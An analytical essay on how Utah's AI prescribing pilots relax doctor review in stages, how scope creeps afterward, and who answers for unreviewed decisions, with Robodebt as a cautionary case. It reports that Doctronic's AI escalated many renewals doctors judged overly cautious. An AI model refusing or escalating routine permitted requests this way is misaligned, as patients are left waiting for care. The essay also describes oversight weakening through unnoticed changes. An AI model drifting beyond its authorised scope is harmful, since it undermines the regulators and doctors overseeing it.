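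The AI may renew only the 192 medicines on a closed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The company also left out all injectable drugs as a precaution, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Many of the medicines are routine, such as blood-pressure tablets, statins and vitamins, but the list has also included blood thinners, antidepressants and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

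A patient who wants a renewal opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks her name and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either authorises the renewal or sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

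The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter describes trying to renew a normally eligible prescription in Salt Lake City. The site refused the request and passed it to a doctor by video.

### The first 250 patients

News reports differed on how long doctors would check every renewal. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% after that. Axios, citing Politico, also gave the figure as 250 prescriptions per drug class. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors would review a 10% sample in the second phase.

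Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the signed agreement as Schedule B, defines the first two phases of review by number of patients, not drugs. In phase one, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone out. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, study the escalated cases every quarter, and carry out a wider review once a year.

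It makes a large difference whether the 250 are counted per drug class or across the whole service. The drug list has nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would have required doctors to approve 2,250 renewals in advance. A rule of 250 patients for the whole service averages little more than one patient per drug, and the patients will not be spread evenly, because many people take a common statin and very few take flecainide. Phase one could therefore end before any doctor had checked how the AI handles some of the riskier drugs. The press version would have tested this better, though its second stage was much weaker than the real one.

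In phase two, doctors review renewals too late to stop a wrong one from reaching the patient, but they can still limit the harm. If a doctor finds a mistake on the third day of a 90-day supply, the patient can stop before taking the remaining 87 days of tablets. That is probably soon enough for a statin, but a patient on a blood thinner could bleed within those three days. The agreement sets no deadline for the doctor's check.

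Schedule B also sets no minimum standard for the AI's performance. Doctronic has to measure how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and later how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, but none of these rates has to meet a set figure. Read literally, phase one ends with the 250th patient, however well or badly the AI has done. The schedule would need performance conditions to count as graduated autonomy.

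### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

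Doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the AI and the first doctor agreed on about 85, including roughly 66 renewals and 19 escalations. The doctors thought the AI was too willing to renew in six or seven cases and too cautious in about nine.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would run from about 86% to 94%. That range is too wide to show whether doctors agree with the AI as often as the state might want, and it cannot reveal rare, dangerous errors.

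The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the 91% because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Suppose two doctors read every recommended renewal and each independently wanted more information in 9% of them. The AI would score 99% if only one doctor had to agree and 83% if both did, even though its decisions were the same. Counting either doctor's agreement also doesn't show which doctor was right when they disagreed, since the one who asked for a blood test may have been more careful.

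The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which has a business reason to want phase two. Many of these cases are close calls, and even an honest doctor who knows what her employer hopes for may settle them in its favour. She also judges the renewal from the history that the AI has gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a new diagnosis, or the patient left it out, the doctor would probably agree with a renewal that both of them should have refused. According to minutes published by the State of Utah, Dr. Smith of the medical licensing board warned that the AI's reading can be only as good as the information it has.

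Utah has also used a more sensible comparison. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Doctors disagree about renewals, so nobody should expect the AI to match all of them.

Some early evidence on severity is reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* web page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement on a published scale, and none of the reported cases went above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

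Doctronic may now change the system that produced these results. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations too cautious. The state's office welcomed the caution and did not feel any urgency to reduce it. Adjusting the AI would mostly affect borderline cases, where a wrong approval is most likely. The 91% would then describe the old settings, and before anyone relied on that figure, doctors would need to check the newly approved kinds of case in advance.

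### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Its members argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor has to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

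The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They added that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before phase two began, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

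The reply was a fair answer to a demand for immediate suspension, since the pilot had not yet taken any decision away from doctors. It did not address the board's objection to the later phases. It improved on the agreement by making phase two depend on results as well as the number of patients. But "consistent safety" has no numerical threshold, so the state can decide afterwards whether Doctronic has achieved it.

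The board's complaint about missing information led the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to consider, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full health record. Dispensing records show what a patient collected from the pharmacy, but not her kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital note advising her to stop a drug.

The office pointed out that people already renew prescriptions on limited information. Pharmacists in Utah may provide an emergency refill of a medicine on file without the prescriber's authorisation, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient. The alternative to the AI is therefore often a rushed approval, not the careful assessment described in the board's letter. But the office conceded that a pharmacist meets the patient and may know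 her history, and that missing records matter most in long-term treatment.

Going without a renewal also harms patients. The office cited an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. According to another figure it cited, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Strictly requiring full records would exclude many of the people who have the most trouble getting renewals. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and record their reasons if they decline both.

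The office was less convincing when it argued that full records matter less here because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memorandum, it proposed that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, have current laboratory values on file before a renewal. It also wanted a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, and it wanted flecainide removed from the list. All of these drugs had passed the earlier expert review, so a closed list limits what the AI may renew but does not guarantee that every drug on it is suitable.

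The office also proposed fixed intervals at which some of these patients must see a doctor. A patient on one of the three anticlotting drugs would first get 30 days' supply, then see a doctor at about day 90 and have a doctor's review twice a year. If she reported unusual bruising or an upcoming operation, the AI would have to escalate. This seems a better way to handle risk than one review rate for the whole list, because doctors spend their time on the patients most likely to need it.

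The dispute also changed how the state oversees the pilot. The state set up a working group with the medical board and began an independent review of Doctronic's data. According to the state's slides, one drug has been removed from the list. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. That condition is practical, because doctors with no tie to the company could reread a random sample of phase-one cases with the patients' full records, including cases in which the company's doctors had agreed with the AI.

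Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raised the broader concern that staged programmes turn continuous human review into episodic review. This is true of phase three, where doctors will see at most one in ten renewals. But carefully reviewing a random tenth of renewals may well reveal more about the system than glancing at all of them, although it doesn't protect patients whose renewals aren't reviewed.

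Phase two had not begun by October 2026, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described the pilot. Nine months after launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The agreement's 12 months were due to end later that month unless it was extended. Doctronic's results therefore all come from a period of full review. They are evidence about whether to relax that review, but there are no results yet from relaxing it.

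### Nolla's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in Utah. Its app goes further than Doctronic's by issuing first prescriptions, but for a much milder condition. It treats adults with mild to moderate acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The patient scans her face and answers questions about her health. The app then scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It cannot prescribe pills, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it must exclude some patients, including those who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

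The review stages resemble Doctronic's. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a company adviser put the second stage at about 500 patients.

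Nolla's agreement, however, sets a pass mark. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app's prescriptions must match the reviewing doctor's decision at least 95% of the time before Nolla can advance. The app must also catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and must be passed to a doctor immediately. The state must still approve the move. HealthDay reports that two other new pilots in Utah need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

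| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | 95% |
| Missed hard stops allowed | No rule | None |
| State's role in advancing | Added later by letter | Approval required |

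Separate conditions for agreement and for hard stops are an improvement, because average agreement can be high even when a prescription is dangerous. Nolla also met the medical board before launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews, so the company does not evaluate its work alone. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

Doctronic would have failed Nolla's 95% test if only the first doctor's agreement counted (91%), but passed if either doctor's agreement was enough (97%). The wording of such a condition can therefore matter more than the number in it. Two doctors check each of Nolla's first prescriptions, so the state needs to specify how to count cases where only one of them agrees. Requiring both to agree would be safer for a product that has treated almost nobody.

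A hundred patients is also a very small sample for either test. An app with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach 95 out of 100 about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fall short about 20% of the time. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla claims a rate of more than 96% from its own tests, so Nolla could easily fail by chance.

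The condition on hard stops is weaker than it looks, because few of the first 100 patients may have one. If five do, an app that misses one hard stop in three still has a 13% chance of catching all five. The state could cheaply strengthen the test by also trying the app on a few hundred invented patients, each with a hard stop. Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, but the state would do better to write the test patients itself and keep them secret.

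It is slightly odd that the numerical conditions apply to Nolla's creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not to Doctronic's blood thinners. This is probably because Nolla came second, after the argument with the medical board. The state could add the same conditions to Doctronic's agreement.

### When to restore review

A system may not stay as good as it was during its test, so an organisation should restore an earlier stage of review after any of four kinds of event.

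The clearest reason to restore review is a severe error, such as a missed hard stop or a renewal that seriously harms a patient. One case should be enough, since the organisation relaxed review on the understanding that such cases would not occur. Review need not return for the whole service. If the AI renewed a blood thinner for a patient who had reported bleeding, doctors could go back to approving all blood thinners in advance while statin renewals continued as before.

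The organisation should also restore human review when the system changes, at least for the cases the change affects. Such changes include a new model, a new drug on the list and the kind of tuning Doctronic has in mind. Review should also return if the doctors fall behind with their checks, because a weekly check that happens after two months offers little protection.

The last reason is that doctors agree with the system less often, which is hard to detect from a small sample. Suppose Doctronic reaches phase three, renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and has doctors read 5% of them. If they normally question 9% of renewals, they will question four or five of the 50 they read. A rule that restores full review when they question nine or more would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. But if the true rate doubled to 18%, the rule would trigger full review in only 56% of months. If doctors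 read 10% of renewals and the limit were 15, it would do so in about four months out of five, with roughly the same risk of a false alarm. The agreement leaves open whether doctors read 5% or 10%, and that choice affects how long a deterioration could go undetected.

Doctronic's agreement contains no rule of this kind. Instead, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can prescribe further safeguards, demand a plan if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, and end the agreement at any time for any reason. It could also restore full review at any time. But somebody in the office has to notice a problem in the monthly reports and be willing to act on it, when patients will by then depend on the service. Holland & Knight describe what Nolla must achieve to advance, but mention no result that would automatically return it to an earlier stage.

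An automatic rule is easier to apply because the company accepted it before anyone knew whom it would hurt, but it still needs doctors to carry it out. A company that has kept only enough reviewers for a 5% sample cannot suddenly review every renewal, so restoring phase one would in practice mean closing the service or making patients wait. The agreement could require Doctronic to keep enough doctors on call, or to limit its patients to the number its doctors could handle under full review.

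### A small debt and an arbitration award

In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software can draft a reminder, a formal demand and then the court claim. It is not allowed to propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and the client must approve each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for the firm's work.

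The ban on case law prevents a known type of error, so nobody has to catch it. Requiring the client's approval lets the client check the facts and decide whether to use a legal power at all. A plumber who is owed £3,000 can check whether the software has the right customer, sum and dates, and he can choose not to sue a customer who has just lost her job. But he probably cannot tell whether the interest is correct or whether the law supports the claim, so his approval is no substitute for a solicitor's.

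At the launch, co-founder Philip Young reportedly planned to check all of the software's output himself and move to a sample later. In Utah's terms, that would skip phase two, in which a lawyer would read every claim soon after it goes out. The regulator's announcement gave no error rate that the firm had to reach first. A middle stage would be useful because the firm can correct or withdraw a claim in the days after filing it. The customer being sued has the most to lose and has no part in approving the claim. In England, someone who ignores a claim for a fixed sum can lose by default, without a judge considering whether she owes the money. Before the solicitors move to a sample, they should look separately at claims that nobody has answered, because neither the customer nor a court will have tested them.

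The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, kept full human review when it launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The service began with construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award, so in the terms used for permits, the software only prepares the decision.

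Utah's middle stage would be of little use to the association. Once an arbitrator has issued an award, she can usually correct only slips such as a wrong sum, and courts will set an award aside on very few grounds. A reviewer who found a mistake in the reasoning a week after the award could do almost nothing for the party who lost. If the association wanted to let the software decide small disputes alone, it would first have to make the awards reversible, for instance by treating each one as provisional for two weeks, during which either side could demand a human arbitrator.

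The association can also collect the evidence for such a step now. A low rate of changes to the drafts would not be enough, because automation bias may lead arbitrators to accept drafts they should have changed. In a random share of cases, with the parties' consent, the association could have the arbitrator decide the case before she sees the draft, and have a second arbitrator examine both her decision and the draft.

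## How scope grows after approval

When Utah's doctors stop checking every prescription, the state will be assuming that the system they checked is still running and still doing the same work. That assumption may hold when an organisation relaxes review but no longer hold a year later, even if no single event seemed worth reporting.

### Creep and authorised expansion

Scope creep occurs when a system's use grows beyond the task for which an organisation tested and authorised it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines the closely related term function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's ...". The system ends up doing a different kind of thing, but each step looks like slightly more of the same. Innovation can transform a system just as much, but according to the announcement of Tilburg University's *TILT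 seminar* on the paper, function creep differs because people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion.

Suppose the permit program, which renews permits for residents with matching addresses, begins to grant first-time permits as well. Regardless of how the decisions turn out, this is an authorised expansion if the council recognises it as a new task, has officers test the program on first-time applications and then votes for the change based on the results. It is scope creep if the permit office just switches the function on because the two forms are nearly identical.

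A council might also vote for the change without asking for a test. The program would then be authorized to do the new task without any evidence that it can. A signature is therefore a poor way to tell expansion from creep unless the person signing knew what was changing and had evidence that the program could handle it.

### Seven routes

New types of case are the easiest kind of growth to notice. When the permit office adds students, the error rate from the original test no longer applies to everyone applying. The test also didn't measure whether the program recognises student files it should escalate. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, a group that includes weight-loss drugs, once its system has proved safe. A good record with tablets would be weak evidence that the AI could handle these drugs safely,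 because it would have to ask about different side effects.

A new action can make the old evidence irrelevant even if the cases stay the same. A system that renews a prescription relies on a doctor's earlier diagnosis. If it starts to choose the first treatment, it has to make that diagnosis itself, and even a long record of correct renewals doesn't measure how well it diagnoses. The same applies if the permit program moves from granting permits to cancelling them. The city accepted the program's errors when they meant wrongly granted permits, but a wrong cancellation takes a permit away from someone who relies on it.

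Higher volume may undermine the approval even if the error rate stays the same. If a severe error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, an office that makes 1,000 decisions a month will see one about every ten months. At 50,000 a month, it will see five every month. The approval rested on the judgement that the remaining harm was tolerable and that the complaints desk could put it right, which may no longer hold at the higher volume. Volume can also grow because the same people use a service more often. Pavelle described repeat use of Doctronic's service as "off the charts", with patients returning almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

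An organisation that loosens the threshold for escalation changes which cases the system decides alone. If Doctronic tuned its AI to approve 82 of every 100 requests instead of 72, and doctors agreed with only six of the ten new approvals, the first doctor's agreement rate would fall from 91% to about 87%. A small monthly sample could easily miss that drop. Utah's agreements treat escalation as correct behaviour, and the state says a company gains nothing under them by escalating less. But a patient whose request goes to a doctor may not come back, which gives the company an incentive to escalate less that no agreement can remove.

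A change to a model can go unnoticed because the product keeps its name. In the commentary that TechTarget reports, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello warned that once a health system has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. In its proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the signed agreement, Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that bring clinical outcomes into the AI's training, but sets no test that an updated version must pass before it handles patients. After such an update, only the evidence about the fixed code around the model clearly still applies.

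Users may also apply a system to a new purpose. The AI Now Institute gives the example of an employer who uses a system that controls workers' access to a site to record their attendance. The city's housing department might likewise use the permit program's address check to look for benefit fraud. The check would be as accurate as before, but a mismatch would now start an investigation instead of sending a renewal to an officer. The permit office tested the check for a purpose in which false alarms did little harm, and it may never learn about the new use.

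In the last route, scope grows without any change to the system. As staff leave, the organisation loses its ability to take the work back, although every escalation rule and off switch assumes that a competent person is available. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, quoted in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035. He sees AI as a bridge to a new model of care, and he may well be right that Utah needs one. But if the permit office needs five officers to handle 1,000 applications a month and keeps only one, switching off the program leaves about 800 applicants waiting every month. Officials will tolerate many errors before they do that. The office also can no longer measure how well officers would decide the same files, so it has no human standard to compare the program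 with.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an office removing the checks around a familiar method and applying it to far more people. It used data matching and arithmetic, not AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes a 2015 budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The measure began as a pilot and grew in later budgets.

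The scheme relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings over much longer periods. The program spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose her job and claim a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full benefit. But averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit by A$400, so the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. The same calculation would be correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

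Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings over a whole year. This is a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People with irregular work are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year.

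Officials had used averaged figures before 2015, but people checked the cases. An officer with the woman's payslips could see that her job had ended before her claim began. Any good results from that period came from averaging and the officer's checks together, so they were not evidence of how averaging would perform without those checks. Under Robodebt, people who received a notice had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips several years old.

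The program applied its rule reliably, but the rule itself was wrong, as with the immigration board's weekend deadlines. A test against the department's own formula would therefore have shown perfect agreement. To find the error, somebody had to compare the debts with actual fortnightly pay or check whether the Social Security Act allowed the calculation. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that there had been remarkably little interest in ensuring that the scheme was legal.

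Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,300 a person, with more than 1,700 people added each week on average. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaged income was not valid. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June. The commission's final report, in July 2023, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Act's rules on calculating income.

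Robodebt had formal authority throughout. Ministers funded it, and each expansion had its own budget decision. Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, says the scheme went through several versions under different names between the pilot and late 2019. The repeated approvals did not help, because nobody with the power to stop the scheme used them to reconsider whether averaging was a lawful way to establish a debt.

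### Utah from January to October

In January 2026 Utah announced a programme of routine prescription refills. The bill's sponsor described its principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's news release. By June the state had also approved Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs. In October it added three more pilots. August AI renews prescriptions, and Nolla issues first prescriptions for acne. Expect Fitness's software instead assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and drafts exercise plans for them, as Holland & Knight explain. The state also signed master agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which set terms for testing AI tools. Margaret Busse, the head of the Department of Commerce, told KPCW that most patients in Utah will probably encounter the technology through those two health systems.

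There is a good case that the state is extending the pilots cautiously. Each has its own signed and published agreement covering one company, one product and one set of tasks. Doctronic still may not start a treatment, so the state has kept the promise it made to the medical board in April. It allowed Nolla to start treatments in a separate decision about creams. The terms have also become stricter. Legion has a shorter drug list than Doctronic and must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. August AI's pilot includes outside evaluators, better use of health records and a formula for judging which drugs are too risky.

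Doctronic's scope has shrunk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the state removed flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital from Doctronic's list of medicines. The state also now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can leave phase one, instead of 250 across the whole service. In the pilots that start new treatments, a severe adverse event returns the system to full review by doctors, which Doctronic's original agreement did not require.

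The argument that this is scope creep is about the programme as a whole. Utah authorised first prescriptions before it had any results from relaxing review of renewals. Doctronic's proposal had called refills "an ideal starting point" and mentioned managing chronic conditions as a later possibility. Gerke and colleagues said in a New England Journal of Medicine article, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, that the pilot could lead to more products, autonomous first prescriptions and wider geographic use. By October the first two had happened. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that people say yes to one use of AI and soon find much more of it in healthcare than they had envisioned.

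Some claims about these systems have expanded faster than their permissions. Nolla may prescribe only acne creams and gels, but its founder called it "the first ever end-to-end AI doctor", according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. The state's office says that "nothing is excluded forever", but that it demands more evidence as the risk rises. It has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, according to slides from the State of Utah.

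The cautious reading is stronger for the individual pilots, mainly because each one starts again with doctors reviewing every case. Nolla doesn't need Doctronic's results if doctors check its own first prescriptions before they go out. As long as each pilot starts this way, it adds risk without relying on evidence from an earlier one.

The expansion would become scope creep if Utah, or anyone else, began to use earlier pilots as a reason to shorten the first stage of later ones. State officials hope that other states will recognise Utah's validations, and Doctronic has been in talks about Arizona and Wyoming. Patients there may have different illnesses, records and access to doctors, so the cases behind Utah's approval might not represent them. No single agreement settles whether Utahns want software to diagnose and treat them at all. The office reports to the legislature every year on its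 pilots and findings, and legislators could take up that question directly instead of letting a series of contracts decide it.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the program starts with a 2% error rate, and the permit office accepts any change that raises the rate by no more than half a percentage point. After six such changes, the error rate could be 5%. The council would have rejected a single proposal to go from 2% to 5%, but nobody proposed that. Statisticians who run clinical trials call this problem biocreep. A new drug can pass a trial despite being slightly worse than the old one, and then become the standard for the next drug. The remedy is to compare every version with the original and set one limit on the total decline.

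Growth in tasks is harder to add up because no single number measures it. The program might begin with renewals for long-standing residents. In the second year, after a good test, the office adds students. In the third, it lets the program cancel permits when the population register shows that someone has moved away, and tests this on the files of long-standing residents because they are the easiest to verify. Each extension was reasonable, but together they let the program cancel the permit of a student who registers at her parents' house for the summer. Nobody has tested cancellations on students or decided that the program should cancel their permits without an officer.

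Different people usually approve each step. The manager who adds cancellations doesn't revisit her predecessor's decision about students, because she is asked only about this year's change. Reversing an earlier step also becomes harder as residents come to expect quick decisions and officers leave. Koops connects function creep with incremental policy-making and with ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to undo. Together, these explain how a system can end up with a scope that no one approved as a whole.

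### Safeguards and where they fail

An end date is the simplest safeguard, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy emphasises that it must decide whether a pilot continues. But end dates can be extended: Doctronic's agreement allows one extension, whereas the office now says it may grant two, so a one-year test could last three years. An end date also does little if patients depend on the service and no doctors are available to replace it. Each renewal should therefore require evidence that the organisation can still manage without the system, for instance from one week a year in which staff do all the work.

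Testing each extension afresh addresses the loss of evidence, but only if somebody recognises the extension. An office is likely to test its program before adding students, but it may regard a lower escalation threshold as routine maintenance. The test must also match the new risk. If Doctronic's medication groups are the classes in its drug list, the group for drugs that affect clotting contains aspirin as well as the far riskier apixaban and rivaroxaban. Aspirin could account for most of the 250 prescriptions the group needs to advance. Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the test further, because one patient with three prescriptions counts three times.

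The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get changes authorised in advance. Under its 2024 guidance, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, individually and in combination. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

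A similar plan for the permit program might allow monthly retraining on new lease formats. Each new version would have to decide 2,000 reserved files with a wrongful refusal rate of no more than 2%, both overall and among students, or the old version would stay in place. This works well for foreseeable technical updates, and the office has to choose the pass mark before it has a new version to defend. If the developers use the same 2,000 files every month, however, they will gradually fit the program to those files, so the office has to replace them. A plan is also hard to keep when the model belongs to an outside supplier that updates it on its own schedule. A plan broad enough to cover every change the company might want would authorise scope creep in advance.

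Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An organisation that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties, as does one that puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, a housing department would take on these duties if it used an AI permit tool to decide benefit claims.

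These duties, like the Act's other high-risk duties, do not apply yet, and they leave several of the seven routes open. A tenfold rise in volume does not change the system's purpose and may not affect its compliance. The same is true when the last officer who could do the work leaves. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, so the company that wants the change also decides whether it is substantial. Many small changes can each fall below the threshold. Assessors could reduce that problem by comparing the current system with the one originally assessed, not with last month's version.

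Public registers let outsiders make that comparison. Utah's office publishes every agreement with its date, its term and the rules the state has set aside, so anyone can follow the programme from refills to acne. But this list won't show a lower escalation threshold, a new model or a department's loss of its reviewers unless the state requires companies to report them. A renamed system can also look like a new one, as could have happened with Robodebt. A more useful register would have one permanent entry for each system, showing its original and current scope, the number of decisions it makes each month, and the name of the person who approved each change. A councillor who had missed the intermediate changes could then see that a program approved for 200 renewals a day now cancels permits, and ask for a vote on that.

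## Who answers for a decision no human reviewed

Suppose Utah has begun to let Doctronic's AI send renewals to pharmacies before a doctor reads them. A patient who takes a blood thinner tells the AI that she was in hospital last month with a bleeding ulcer. The AI wrongly classifies the ulcer as an old problem and renews the drug, and a week later she bleeds again. She will want someone to pay for her treatment and explain why the drug was renewed, and she may want to know who was at fault. If a doctor had assessed her and signed the prescription, she could start with that doctor. Because no doctor did, she may have to go to several people, each of whom may send her to another.

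### Paying, explaining and taking the blame

Someone is liable if the law requires her to pay for a harm or put it right. She is answerable if she owes reasons for a decision to the people it affects, or to a body such as a council or court. She is blameworthy if she did something morally wrong. It is fair to blame her only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, about the risk.

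The duty to pay, the duty to explain and the blame often fall on the same person, but they don't have to. A delivery company has to pay when its driver carelessly hits a parked car, even if its directors did nothing wrong. A minister may have to explain a mistake by an official she has never met, without paying anything herself. An engineer who hides a known fault deserves blame even if his employer pays the whole bill. Likewise, the patient may be owed money and an explanation even if nobody is to blame for her bleeding.

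### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap concerns blame. No doctor saw the patient's request, the engineers could not have predicted that the model would misread that particular sentence, and the managers relied on good test results. Blaming the software makes no sense because it isn't a moral agent. The decision harmed the patient, yet there may be nobody she can fairly blame. She could have fairly blamed a doctor who carelessly made the same mistake.

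The gap is harder to close when many people contribute to a system. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, observe that the harm agents do usually comes from a combination of problems, such as poor data, overbroad authority, weak escalation rules and ambiguous instructions, rather than a single defective action. Different people may be responsible for each problem. If several agents work in sequence, one may treat another's error as fact and take an irreversible step before any human has seen the whole chain.

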